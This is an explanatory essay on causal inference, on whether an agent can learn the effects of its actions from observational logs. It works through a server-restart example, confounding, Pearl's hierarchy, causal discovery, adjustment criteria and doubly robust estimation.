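# Can an agent learn what its actions do from observational data alone?

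## What is the difference between seeing an action and taking it?

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, such as whether a drug cures a disease, whether a training course raises wages, or whether restarting a server gets it running again. Its best tool is the randomised experiment, which in the drug example means choosing at random who gets the drug. Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman showed the value of randomising in farm trials about a century ago. Large technology companies now run hundreds of thousands of experiments a year, as Cinelli, Feller and colleagues note in *Challenges in Statistics* (2025).

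But much of what we know about effects doesn't come from experiments. Researchers came to agree, despite Fisher's objections, that smoking causes lung cancer, although nobody had randomly assigned people to smoke. They relied largely on observational data, meaning records in which someone or something other than the learner chose the action for its own reasons.

An agent, human or artificial, may have only observational records to learn from. Sometimes experiments cost too much; a bank will not repeatedly take down its payment system to find out which repair works best. Sometimes a wrong action does irreversible harm, like wiping a disk or withholding treatment from a dying patient. Laws or contracts forbid other experiments. The owners of an AI agent may also let it read the logs but not touch the machines until they trust its judgment, so it has to learn what its actions do before taking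 any.

### A log of server repairs

Suppose an agent will take over server repair from human operators and has only their log to learn from. Each entry records a fault, whether the operator restarted the server, and whether the server recovered. Half of all faults are severe. The operators can see which ones, but the log doesn't record severity. They restart the server in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. A restart raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50% for severe faults and from 90% to 95% for mild ones.

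Per thousand faults, that works out as follows.

| | Restarted | of which recovered | Left alone | of which recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe faults (500) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild faults (500) | 100 | 95 (95%) | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| All faults (1,000) | 500 | 295 (59%) | 500 | 390 (78%) |

The agent can see only the bottom row. Servers recovered 59% of the time after a restart and 78% of the time without one, so restarting appears to lower the recovery rate by 19 percentage points. An agent that treated this difference as the effect of restarting would stop restarting servers.

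Suppose someone else sets the action, so that it no longer depends on the operators' judgment. Half the faults are severe and half are mild. If every server is restarted, 50% of the severe faults and 95% of the mild ones recover, for an overall rate of 72.5%. If no server is restarted, the rates are 30% for severe faults and 90% for mild ones, or 60% overall. Restarting therefore raises the recovery rate by 12.5 percentage points. An experiment that decided each restart by a coin flip would give the same result, because severe faults would make up half of both the restarted group and the other group.

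The two calculations use the same recovery rates for severe and mild faults, but different mixes of the two. Of the 500 servers that the operators restarted, 80% had severe faults, and 42% would have recovered without a restart. Restarting them raised that rate by 17 points, to 59%. The servers that the operators left alone recovered at a rate of 78%, which is 36 points above 42% because most of them had mild faults. Comparing the two groups directly combines the 17-point gain from restarting with this 36-point gap from fault severity, so the restarted servers' recovery rate is 19 points lower.

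Severity is a confounder here because it affects both the action and the outcome, and it is a hidden one because nobody recorded it. Economists usually face hidden confounding because they mostly study people who know more than the researcher does and who act on the results they expect, as Imbens points out in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019). Operators are doing their job well when they save restarts for the servers that most need them, but the better they do this, the more misleading their log becomes.

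### Conditioning and intervening

The two calculations measure different things, and ordinary probability has notation for only one of them. P(recovery | restart) is the recovery rate among servers that operators restarted, which is 59%. Computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to express the rate that would follow if operators restarted every server. That rate, P(recovery | do(restart)), is 72.5%. *An Overview of Causal Inference using Kernel Embeddings* (2024) explains that conditioning selects the subset of a population that received a treatment, whereas do(a) describes the whole population receiving it. The effect of action a relative to action b is the difference between the outcomes under do(a) and do(b), usually averaged over a population.

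The probability of an outcome after seeing an action can differ from its probability after taking that action by any amount short of 1. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof based on the extreme case, where a common cause determines both variables and neither affects the other. For example, a power cut might light a warning lamp and stop the fans. Someone who sees the lamp lit can then be sure that the fans have stopped, but switching the lamp on by hand doesn't change the probability that they have stopped, which is still the probability of a power cut.

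### Two languages for effects

Researchers write this down in two main ways. The first uses potential outcomes, which Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended to observational data in 1974. Before anyone acts, every fault has two potential outcomes: Y(1) if the server is restarted and Y(0) if it is not. The effect of restarting that one server is Y(1) − Y(0). Because an effect is a difference, it is always relative to some alternative, as Holland insists in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). "The effect of restarting" is undefined until someone specifies whether the alternative is waiting, reinstalling or calling an engineer.

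Only one of the two outcomes happens for each unit. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference and described two ways around it, both of which require assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. One is to assume that a unit behaves the same on different occasions, which is how people learn what a light switch does. The other is to estimate an average over many units, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], using some units to estimate the average of Y(1) and others to estimate the average of Y(0). In the server example, the average difference is 12.5 points.

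The second language describes the mechanism. Write S for severity, A for the action, Y for recovery, and ε for whatever else plays a part in each:

S = f_S(ε_S)

A = f_A(S, ε_A)

Y = f_Y(S, A, ε_Y)

Intervening means replacing the middle equation with A = a and leaving the other two unchanged. The same model can be drawn as a graph, with arrows from severity to restart, from severity to recovery, and from restart to recovery. In the graph, intervening removes every arrow that points into the action. Any association that remains between action and outcome is the action's effect.

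Translating between the two notations is mostly mechanical. The potential outcome Y(a) is the third equation with a in place of the action, f_Y(S, a, ε_Y) (Wang, Richardson and Robins, *Causal Inference*, 2025). In the other direction, the probability of an outcome y given do(a) is the probability that Y(a) equals y (Pearl, *Causal inference in statistics*, 2009). One type of graph combines both notations. It splits the action into two nodes, one for what the operator would have chosen and one for the value imposed, and relabels everything downstream of the imposed value as a potential outcome.

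Researchers disagree about whether potential outcomes and causal graphs are fully equivalent. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues, 2025) quotes Pearl calling them logically equivalent and cites another author who grants only a weak equivalence. Some quantities are easier to express in one than in the other. For example, the 17-point gain from restarting, among the servers that operators actually restarted, is easy to write with potential outcomes as E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1]. Wang and colleagues note that do-notation can't express this quantity, because it combines the action someone chose with the outcome of a different action. Graphs make it much easier to see which variables matter in a complicated system. With either approach, researchers must supply their own knowledge of the system. Imbens, who mostly works with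 potential outcomes, observes that anyone can think of a reason to add an arrow to a graph, and that the hard part is persuading an audience that an arrow is absent.

### Getting from records to effects

Records can give the average effect only if certain conditions hold. The logged outcome must be the potential outcome for the logged action, which statisticians call consistency. This fails if "restart" covers both a soft reboot and pulling the plug, and the two have different effects. One server's outcome must also not depend on the actions taken on other servers. This fails if restarting one server pushes its traffic onto its neighbours.

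The next assumption, unconfoundedness, is that among cases with the same values of the recorded variables, the action was as good as random. In symbols, A is independent of Y(a) given L, where L is the recorded variables. The last assumption, overlap, is that every action of interest had some chance of being taken in every kind of case. If the operators had restarted every server with a severe fault, no record could show how such servers fare when left alone.

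When all of these hold, the average effect is

E_L[ E(Y | A = 1, L) − E(Y | A = 0, L) ]

or in words: compare restarted and unrestarted servers within each kind of fault, then average the differences in the proportions in which the kinds occur. Had the operators written severity down, the agent could have taken the 20-point gain for severe faults and the 5-point gain for mild ones, weighted them equally, and arrived at 12.5. The naive comparison uses the same recovery rates, but it weights the restarted servers' rates by the mix of faults among restarted servers and the others' rates by the mix among the others.

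Real logs meet these conditions only roughly, and it can be unclear whether an action counts as an intervention at all. A restart command that also pages an engineer, for example, changes more than the restart. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) describes a modeller who accepts an action as the intended intervention only when the result matches her prediction, so no result could prove her wrong. The paper argues that the standard theory has no criterion for deciding whether her model failed or her action was not the intervention she meant. An agent that reasons about do(restart) therefore needs some grounds other than a successful prediction for thinking that its restart command carries out that intervention.

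Identification means proving that, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of a given kind would determine the effect uniquely, while estimation means getting close to that value with the data at hand. More data reduce sampling error, which is a problem of estimation. With 100 faults in the log, split evenly between restarted and unrestarted servers, the standard error on the 19-point gap is about 9 points, and with a million faults it is under a tenth of a point. But the gap is still a wrong estimate of what restarting does. Because the log omits severity, it is compatible with many different effects however long it grows, and an agent that relied on the shrinking standard error would become more confident that restarts do harm.

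### Averages and single cases

An average effect can hide very different effects on individuals. A table in Miguel Hernán and James Robins's textbook, also called *Causal Inference* (2024), shows whether each of twenty members of Zeus's family would die with and without a heart transplant. Ten would die if everyone had the operation and ten would die if no one did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six of them and save six others.

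In practice, investigators never have such a table, because it lists both potential outcomes for each person and they can observe only one. That matters for counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened in a particular past case had someone acted differently. In an example that Wang and colleagues borrow, someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin toss, and you call heads and lose. A policy of calling heads rather than tails has an average effect of zero, but calling tails on this toss would have won you $10,000.

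The server agent faces a less tidy version of this problem. Suppose an operator restarted a server with a severe fault and it recovered, and the agent needs to know whether the restart caused the recovery. Suppose also that of 100 such faults, 50 recover with a restart and 30 without. If the 30 are all among the 50, the restart made the difference for 20 of the 50 recoveries, or 40%. If restarts instead revive only servers that would have stayed down, and break the ones that would have recovered anyway, the restart caused all 50 recoveries. The second case seems unlikely, but the two recovery rates don't rule it out. A perfect experiment would produce the same two rates and leave the same range, from 40% to 100%.

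Someone assigning blame after an outage, or a court deciding liability, needs the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in that case under a different action. An agent deciding what to do next can usually rely on an action's average effect, preferably in similar cases, and that is much easier to estimate.

### Where the records come from

How much an agent can learn from a set of records depends on why the actions in them varied. When the records are of other actors, as in the operators' log, those actors may have seen things that nobody wrote down. Demonstrations, manuals and videos of people at work have the same problem, and often include even less about what the person could see.

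Logs from a period when the agent was already choosing its own actions look more promising. If those choices depended only on recorded history and every action had some chance of being taken, then what followed an action in the log is what would follow if someone intervened to set that action. *WhatIf* (2026) proves this for robots handling objects.

Natural variation means differences in the action caused by something unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a rota drawn up weeks ahead assigns some shifts to an operator who restarts nearly everything and others to one who rarely restarts anything. Severe faults are equally common on both operators' shifts, so if more servers recover on the first operator's shifts, and the two do nothing else differently, the restarts are probably the reason. The agent can learn this even if the log doesn't record severity. An early example is John Snow's work on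 cholera in the 1850s, which compared where cases occurred with where people got their water.

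## Why can more data not settle the question?

The server agent couldn't learn what restarting does from a longer log, and the same problem arises in other systems. Judea Pearl sorts questions about any system into three layers, and the answers in one layer rarely settle all the questions in the next.

The first layer of Pearl's hierarchy is association, such as how often servers recover after operators restart them. The second is intervention, such as what would happen under do(restart). The third is counterfactual, such as whether a server that recovered after a restart would have recovered without it. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, match the layers to seeing, doing and imagining.

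Someone who knew the full mechanism could answer questions at all three layers. A structural causal model consists of equations like the earlier ones for severity, restarting and recovery, together with the probabilities of the noise terms. Running the equations unchanged gives the first layer, and intervening on the action gives the second. A counterfactual requires keeping only the noise values that fit what happened in the case at hand, replacing the action, and running the equations again. A log gives an agent only the output of these equations.

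### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

According to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, even a very large log would almost never be enough to answer every question about actions. It would be enough if every model that agrees with the true one about associations also agreed with it about interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues describe this case as the second layer (interventions) collapsing into the first (associations).

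The formal version covers models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values. Two models count as the same if they imply the same answer to every counterfactual question. The models then fill a region of many-dimensional space, and those for which any layer collapses have zero volume (Lebesgue measure). A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has probability 0 of being one of them.

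For every causal model, there is another that produces the same records but predicts a different result for some intervention. Suppose first that some variable in the original model affects another. The second model has a single hidden variable, with one value for each possible row of the log, and each value is exactly as common as its row. Every recorded variable copies its entry from that row. This model produces the same records as the original, but none of its recorded variables affects any other, so changing one by hand does nothing to the rest.

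That leaves models in which nothing affects anything, where the rival needs an effect that doesn't show up in the records. Suppose half of all patients take a drug, half of all patients survive, and the two are unrelated. In the rival, patients come in four equally common groups:

- Some take the drug and survive, and would have survived without it.
- Some take the drug and die, and would have died without it.
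- Some go without and survive, and would have survived with it.
- Some go without and die, but the drug would have saved them.

The records look the same as before, yet giving everyone the drug would raise survival from 50% to 75%.

### Two rivals for the server log

Every entry in the server log records one of four results: restarted and recovered, restarted and still down, left alone and recovered, or left alone and still down. In one rival model, every fault belongs to one of these four types from the start. Operators recognise the type and restart only the servers with the first two types of fault. Restarting has no effect in this model, so servers recover at the log's overall rate of 68.5% whether or not they are restarted.

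In another rival explanation, the operators know nothing about the servers and toss a coin to decide whether to restart each one. The restarted and unrestarted groups are then comparable, so restarting itself lowers the recovery rate from 78% to 59%.

| Model | Recovery if all restarted | Recovery if none restarted | Effect of restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators mostly restart severe faults | 72.5% | 60% | +12.5 points |
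| Restarts do nothing | 68.5% | 68.5% | 0 |
| Operators toss a coin | 59% | 78% | −19 points |

All three models produce the same log, however long it runs. The restart comes before the recovery in all three, so timestamps don't distinguish them either. Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove more generally, in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, that observations never determine the results of every intervention, even if the order of events is known.

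The theorem guarantees a dispute about some intervention, but it might not be the one the agent cares about. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) gives a proof that covers any particular action, or sequence of actions, that people sometimes didn't take. For example, a log records what happened to the servers that operators restarted, but not what a restart would have done to the others. Those unseen outcomes could be different, and so could the overall effect of restarting, without any change to the records.

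A more powerful learner has the same problem. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) prove that structural causal models whose equations are neural networks can match any structural causal model on all three layers (observations, interventions and counterfactuals). But many such networks match the same observations while predicting different effects of interventions, and training on observations alone gives no reason to expect the right one.

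Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) put a lower limit on the resulting error in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. Of all the candidate models that fit the training data perfectly, some pair disagrees on the largest share of interventions. Whatever a learner chooses, at least one candidate, if true, would make it wrong on at least half that share. The limit depends on which situations occur in the data, not how often, so seeing the same situations again doesn't lower it.

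They also trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of coloured digits in which the ink colour tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' outputs differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate at which colour-based labels differed from shape-based ones. The ambiguity came from combinations of colour and shape that never occurred in training, not from a hidden common cause, but held-out accuracy still did not reveal it.

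### What the theorem leaves possible

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result, because it concerns data without assumptions. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright sums up the need for causal assumptions as "no causes in, no causes out", and much of causal inference consists of finding assumptions that, combined with data, are enough to answer causal questions.

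Few people who have run servers would believe the rival explanation that restarts do nothing, but they would reject it because of what they know about servers, not because of anything in the log. Likewise, even if the log recorded severity, the agent could trust an adjustment for it only if the operators had used nothing else to decide when to restart. The agent's owners could learn this from the operators but not from the log, which might look the same if the operators had also gone by the sound of the fans.

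*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much these assumptions have to supply. It defines the distance between a lower layer and a higher one as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that can output the higher layer's answers when given the lower layer's answers.

A system has a power supply, ten databases and ten applications, each either up or down. The power is off half the time. The databases go down whenever the power does, and each application needs the power and may need any of the databases. In the log, all 21 components are always up or down together, whichever applications depend on which databases. There are 100 possible dependencies between applications and databases, so 2¹⁰⁰ different systems produce identical logs. If all are equally likely, a learner with only the log has at most one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of getting every dependency right.

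Experiments solve the problem quickly. Switching off one database brings down every application that depends on it, while the other applications still fail only half the time. Ten such experiments, each repeated often enough, reveal all 100 dependencies. In systems of this kind, the information missing from the log grows with the square of the number of variables, although a program of constant length can describe the log.

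This is an extreme case, because no component ever fails on its own. Emadi also proves that knowing the causal graph shrinks the gap to a constant, however many variables there are. The proof assumes that the noise terms are independent, which rules out hidden common causes, and that every combination of values sometimes occurs.

### What perfect experiments leave open

If the owners let the agent run every experiment it likes, the results would settle questions at the second layer but usually not the third. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones survive, both in the records and in a randomised trial. These data cannot show whether a patient who took the treatment and died would have lived without it.

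Suppose a patient was treated and died, and we want the probability that they would have lived without treatment. In one model, half the patients survive and half die regardless of treatment, so the probability is 0. In another, the treatment saves half the patients and kills the other half, so the probability is 1. Both models predict the same results for every observation and experiment, so more data cannot show which probability is correct.

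Such a perfect balance is unusual, but a smaller version of the same method works for almost any model. Ibeling and Icard begin with patients who always recover and patients who never do. They then change a small fraction of the first group so that they recover only with treatment, and an equal number of the second so that they recover only without it. Both recovery rates stay the same, but the treatment now changes the outcome for some patients. The method doesn't work in a fully deterministic system, where every case turns out the same way, and experiments settle the counterfactuals there.

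Ibeling and Icard use this construction to prove a topological version of the theorem. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of statistical tests keeps the rate of false alarms below a fixed bound at every sample size and, if the hypothesis is true, detects it with a probability that approaches 1 as data accumulate. The cases in which experiments settle every counterfactual form what topologists call a meager set, and no verifiable hypothesis can hold only in cases from such a set. So even infinitely many perfect experiments could not confirm an assumption strong enough to let us infer counterfactuals from experimental results in general.

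For example, suppose restarts never break a server that would have recovered by itself. The probability that a restart made the difference, which we earlier could only place between 40% and 100%, would then be exactly 40%. But we can't confirm this assumption from the recovery rates.

An agent can answer some counterfactual questions by combining its log with an experiment. Suppose it learns from the experiment that 600 of every 1,000 servers recover if nobody restarts any. In the log, operators left 500 servers alone, and 390 of those recovered. The other 210 recoveries must come from the 500 servers that operators restarted, so the agent can infer that 42% of those would have recovered without a restart, even though it never observed severity.

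This kind of calculation can change a decision. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine patients choosing between an AI physician and a human doctor. The survival rate is 90% among those who choose the AI and 80% among those who choose the doctor. A trial reverses the ranking, showing that 89% of all patients would survive with the AI and 94% with the doctor. But patients inclined towards the AI would survive 98% of the time with the doctor, and those inclined towards the doctor would survive 85% of the time with the AI. The best policy, with 95% survival, is to give each patient the option they would not have picked.

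### Can data reveal the causal graph?

A causal graph is a valuable assumption, so it would help to learn the graph from data. Researchers call this causal discovery. Many of its methods look for conditional independences, where two variables are unrelated once other variables are held fixed.

Suppose a log records whether each server's queue is long, its memory is full and its responses are slow. A long queue might fill the memory, and full memory might slow the responses. Or slow responses might fill the memory with unfinished requests, and full memory might lengthen the queue. Or full memory might cause both the long queue and the slow responses. In all three cases, queue length and response time are related overall but unrelated among servers with the same memory status.

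Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. Independence tests cannot distinguish them, but the graphs can imply different effects for the same action. Following an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, suppose each variable is in its bad state half the time, and each link in the chain transmits the state correctly 90% of the time. If the queue is at the start of the chain, lengthening it by hand makes responses slow 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the chain runs the other way, lengthening the queue leaves responses slow 50% of the time, as before.

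Data can, however, distinguish one arrangement of the three variables from the others. If queue and response time each affect memory and have no other connection, they are unrelated overall but related among servers with full memory, where a short queue makes slow responses a more likely explanation for the full memory. Memory is then a collider, a variable that two arrows point to. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) explain in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* that independences can at best reveal which variables are directly linked and which are colliders between two unlinked causes.

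How many causal directions the data leave undetermined depends on the graph. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) reports simulations with 50 variables. For randomly generated graphs, the equivalence class was small and few arrows remained undirected. For a simple chain, the class contained 50 graphs, and an algorithm that searched for the best-fitting class found the links but could not determine their directions.

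Restarts and recovery are an even harder case. With only two variables, which are associated, there is no independence to find, so a causal arrow in either direction fits the data.

### When independences mislead

Inferring a graph from the independences in the data also requires faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Faithfulness fails when effects cancel. Suppose, in a linear model, that restarting a server raises free memory by 0.5 units, and each unit raises recovery speed by 0.6. The restart also empties a cache, which lowers recovery speed by 0.3. The total effect of the restart on recovery speed is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.

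The PC algorithm, a standard method, would find no relation between restarts and recovery speed and would remove the link between them. Both would still be related to free memory, so the algorithm would wrongly treat free memory as a collider, meaning a common effect of the two. Its output would then show fast recovery as a cause of free memory.

An algorithm with finite data can't distinguish exact cancellation from near-cancellation. With 10,000 records, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.01. The usual defence of faithfulness covers only exact cancellation, which has probability zero if the coefficients come from a smooth distribution. Uhler and colleagues calculated how much of the space of possible coefficients lies close to a violation of faithfulness. At a threshold of 0.01, the share can be surprisingly large, even with ten variables that average two neighbours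 each.

More data narrow the range of faithful systems that can mislead the PC algorithm, and for any fixed faithful system, the algorithm eventually finds the right equivalence class. But no single sample size is enough for all such systems, because some are arbitrarily close to violating faithfulness. An agent that doesn't already know which system it faces therefore can't tell whether it has enough data.

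*Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) found that apparent violations were very common in its simulations. On data with built-in cancellations, a more cautious variant of the PC algorithm made almost no false discoveries, while the standard version and a well-known alternative both made errors.

Faithfulness can also fail without cancellation. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) discusses parity, as in a staircase light with a switch at each end. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, neither one alone is related to whether the light is on, although together they determine it. According to the paper, such relationships may be rare in nature, and accidental independences in limited samples are the more common problem.

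Experiments are less vulnerable to effects that cancel each other out. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) proves that, in linear models, a method relying only on interventions needs a strictly weaker condition, which is that each direct effect be large enough to detect. Strong effects can meet this condition even when they cancel.

One alternative to faithfulness is covariance-faithfulness, which applies the same requirement to correlations instead of independences. Kugler and colleagues show with examples that neither assumption implies the other. Both are untestable, and in their view researchers favour faithfulness by convention, not for any principled reason.

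### Noise, time and changing surroundings

Other assumptions, such as one about the shape of the noise, can orient the arrows that independences leave undirected. Suppose a cause X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its effect Y is X plus an independent noise term that is also +1 or −1. Subtracting X from Y leaves the noise, which is independent of X.

In the reverse direction, the best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2. The prediction is exact when Y is 2 or −2, but off by 1 when Y is 0. The errors therefore depend on Y, which shows that this direction is wrong. If X and the noise both followed a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the errors would be independent of the predictor in both directions, so they could not be used to tell the directions apart. This approach identifies the whole causal graph when effects are linear, the noise is independent and non-Gaussian, and there are no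 hidden common causes.

Identification doesn't guarantee good estimates, however. In simulations by Kugler and colleagues with 1,000 records, an algorithm based on this idea did better on the chain than the method that ignores the shape of the noise. On random graphs it did worse, even though its assumptions held. They also describe an algorithm that exploits the tendency, in common benchmarks, of variables further down the causal order to have larger variance. On a real log, converting a variable from seconds to milliseconds could change that algorithm's output about what causes what.

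Time order is a safer guide, and server logs usually record it. Uhler and colleagues point out that if the order of the variables is known, each possible arrow needs only one test. The test checks whether the later variable is still related to the earlier one, given all the other variables that came before the later one. Cancellation between paths then no longer matters. But this method also requires that no common causes are missing from the log, as the rival server models showed.

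*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses changes between environments to look for causal models. A model that predicts an outcome from its direct causes should stay accurate when someone intervenes on those causes or changes the surroundings, but a model that relies on other associations may not. The method collects all the models whose accuracy stays the same across environments. Under its assumptions, the causal model is among them with high probability.

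Suppose a second data centre has the same mix of faults, but its operators restart half the servers regardless of severity. Recovery rates there are 72.5% with a restart and 60% without, compared with 59% and 78% at the first site. A model that predicts recovery from restarts alone fails the test. So does one that predicts the same rate for every server, since overall recovery is 68.5% at the first site and about 66% at the second. No model that uses only the recorded variables passes, so the agent can infer that something is missing. But if operators at the second site chose which servers to restart in the same way as those at the first, the rates would be 59% and 78% at both sites, and the misleading model based on restarts alone would pass.

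Using several datasets can also protect against effects that happen to cancel. *Leveraging heterogeneity for identifiability* (2026) simulated systems of 20 variables and deliberately made some effects cancel. The cancellations increased the errors in estimating one graph from one dataset, but made little difference when five or more related graphs were estimated jointly.

### Hidden common causes

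Most of these methods assume causal sufficiency, which means that no unrecorded variable affects two or more recorded ones. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) calls violations of this assumption inevitable in real data, because nobody can record everything. The server log violates the assumption because it omits severity.

Some discovery algorithms allow for hidden common causes, but their answers are less specific. They return a graph in which some links could mean that one variable affects the other, that a hidden variable affects both, or both. Given only data on restarts and recovery, such an algorithm would report a link that could have any of these explanations. Its result still depends on the independences it finds in the data. *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) describes how a single accidental independence can lead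 the search to a graph that no causal system could have, and adds a step to prevent this.

Even a correct graph may not be enough. Emadi constructs 1,024 systems of 20 variables in which hidden causes affect pairs of recorded ones. The systems all have the same observations and the same graph, including the marks for which pairs share a hidden cause, but interventions would have different effects in each. Similarly, even if the server agent had the correct graph, with an arrow from restart to recovery and a hidden cause of both, its log would still fit one model in which restarting helps by 12.5 points and another in which it harms by nearly 19.

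## When is it enough to adjust for what was recorded?

If the operators start writing down how severe each fault is, the agent can adjust for severity and recover the 12.5-point effect of restarting. In do-notation, the adjustment formula is:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_s P(y | a, s) P(s)

With a restart, this gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 95% = 72.5%. Without one, it gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 90% = 60%. The difference is 12.5 points, the same as in a coin-flip experiment. The plain recovery rate among restarted servers is a similar average, but it weights each kind of fault by P(s | a), so severe faults get 80% of the weight instead of half.

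A real log may have hundreds of other columns. Adjusting for some would change nothing, and adjusting for others would make a correct answer wrong.

### Which variables to adjust for

Pearl (2010), in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, sets out a test called the back-door criterion, which uses the causal graph. A back-door path is any route between the action and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the action, such as:

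restart ← severity → recovery

Back-door paths carry association that the action does not cause. Adjusting for a set of variables is enough if the set blocks every back-door path and contains no consequence of the action. Adjusting for a variable blocks a path that runs through it, unless the variable is a collider, which means that two arrows on the path point into it. A collider already blocks the path, and adjusting for it or one of its consequences opens the path.

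The agent doesn't need to record every cause of recovery. Suppose the operators never see severity itself, only a warning light that depends on it:

restart ← light ← severity → recovery

Adjusting for the light works as well as adjusting for severity. More generally, it is always enough to adjust for all the direct causes of an action. An agent can therefore learn the effects of other people's decisions from a record of everything they based those decisions on, even if it doesn't know why servers recover.

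Adjusting for a common effect of the action and the outcome creates bias:

restart → incident report ← recovery

Suppose operators flip a coin to decide whether to restart a faulty server, restarts do nothing, and half of all servers recover. Staff file a report whenever someone restarts a server or a server stays down. Out of 1,000 faults, they file 750 reports. These cover 500 restarted servers, half of which recovered, and 250 servers left alone, none of which recovered. Among faults with a report, restarting seems to raise the recovery rate from 0% to 50%. An agent trained only on incident reports wrongly concludes that restarts help, even if it never chose to adjust for anything.

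A collider can also come before the action:

restart ← cautious operator → disk check ← old server → recovery

Here the raw comparison is correct, because the disk check is a collider and blocks the only back-door path. But if an operator who isn't cautious has checked a disk, the server is probably old. An analysis limited to servers with checked disks would therefore compare cautious operators' restarts with a group of mostly old machines. So an event isn't worth adjusting for just because it happened before the restart.

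Consequences of the action cause a different problem. Suppose restarts help only by freeing memory:

restart → free memory → recovery

Among servers with equal free memory afterwards, restarting makes no difference, so the adjusted effect is zero. It can even be negative if some servers have a memory leak that also slows recovery. A server that is short of memory despite a restart probably has a leak, so it will recover more slowly than one that was not restarted and has equally little memory.

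The back-door criterion is slightly stricter than necessary. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (Wu and Robeva, 2026) describes an exact condition, due to Ilya Shpitser, that allows adjusting for some consequences of the action. For example, if a restart writes a line to a file that nobody reads, adjusting for that line does no harm.

### From the formula to an estimate

With one two-valued variable, the agent can read the recovery rates off a table, but this soon becomes impossible as variables are added. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses a study of how hospital admission affects medical spending. The study's eight control variables define 3,072 combinations, but the data cover only 656 households. Most combinations are therefore empty, and the analysis needs a model to fill the gaps.

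One option is outcome regression, which models the outcome given the action and the recorded variables. The agent fits a model of recovery, predicts each server's recovery with and without a restart, and averages the differences. This estimate of the restart's effect is correct if the outcome model is correct.

Propensity weighting instead models how operators chose the action. The propensity score is the probability of a restart given the recorded variables, which is 0.8 for severe faults and 0.2 for mild ones. The agent divides each restarted server's outcome by its propensity score. This gives more weight to restarted servers with mild faults, which represent the many similar servers that operators left alone. The 200 recoveries from severe faults become 250 and the 95 from mild faults become 475, for a total of 725 per thousand. Dividing the outcomes of the unrestarted servers by the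 probability of no restart gives 600 per thousand.

This method needs a correct propensity model and plenty of overlap. If operators had restarted 99% of servers with severe faults, only five of the 500 would be left for comparison, and each would count as 100 servers. One chance recovery among those five would move the estimate by 10 percentage points.

A doubly robust estimator uses both models and gives the right answer if either is correct. It starts with the outcome model's predictions and adds the average prediction error, weighted by the inverse of the propensity. Suppose the propensities are right, but the outcome model ignores severity and predicts recovery for 59% of servers with a restart. Among restarted servers, this is too high by 36 recoveries for severe faults and too low by 36 for mild ones. Weighting turns these errors into −45 and +180, for a net correction of +135. Adding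 this to the predicted 590 per thousand gives 725, the right answer. If instead the outcome model is right and the propensities are wrong, the errors average zero within each kind of fault, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

### Adding machine learning

With many variables, researchers often want to use flexible machine-learning models for these predictions, which introduces two further errors. These models smooth their predictions by design, which biases them. They also partly memorise the records they were fitted to, so their errors on those records are misleading.

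Double machine learning uses formulas, such as the doubly robust one, in which small errors in the models have almost no effect on the estimate. This property is called Neyman orthogonality. In the doubly robust formula, the remaining error is roughly the product of the two models' errors. If each model is off by about 10%, the estimate is off by about 1%, which is about the size of the sampling error with 10,000 records.

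The remedy for memorisation is cross-fitting. The agent splits the log into, say, five parts. For each part, it fits the models on the other four. It then combines the results from all five.

Ahrens and colleagues tested these methods in a simulation based on 9,915 real households, in which access to a workplace pension plan raised household assets by about $6,889. When all three methods used cross-fitting, the average error was $47 for double machine learning, $595 for outcome regression and $756 for propensity weighting. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time for double machine learning, 83% for outcome regression and 85% for propensity weighting.

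But in this simulation, access to the plan depended only on recorded variables and chance, so there was no hidden confounder. Even then, the choice of model can matter a lot. In the hospital study, the estimated rise in out-of-pocket spending for one group of patients was $2,534 with simple models and $937 with random forests. Both analyses used doubly robust formulas and the same causal assumptions.

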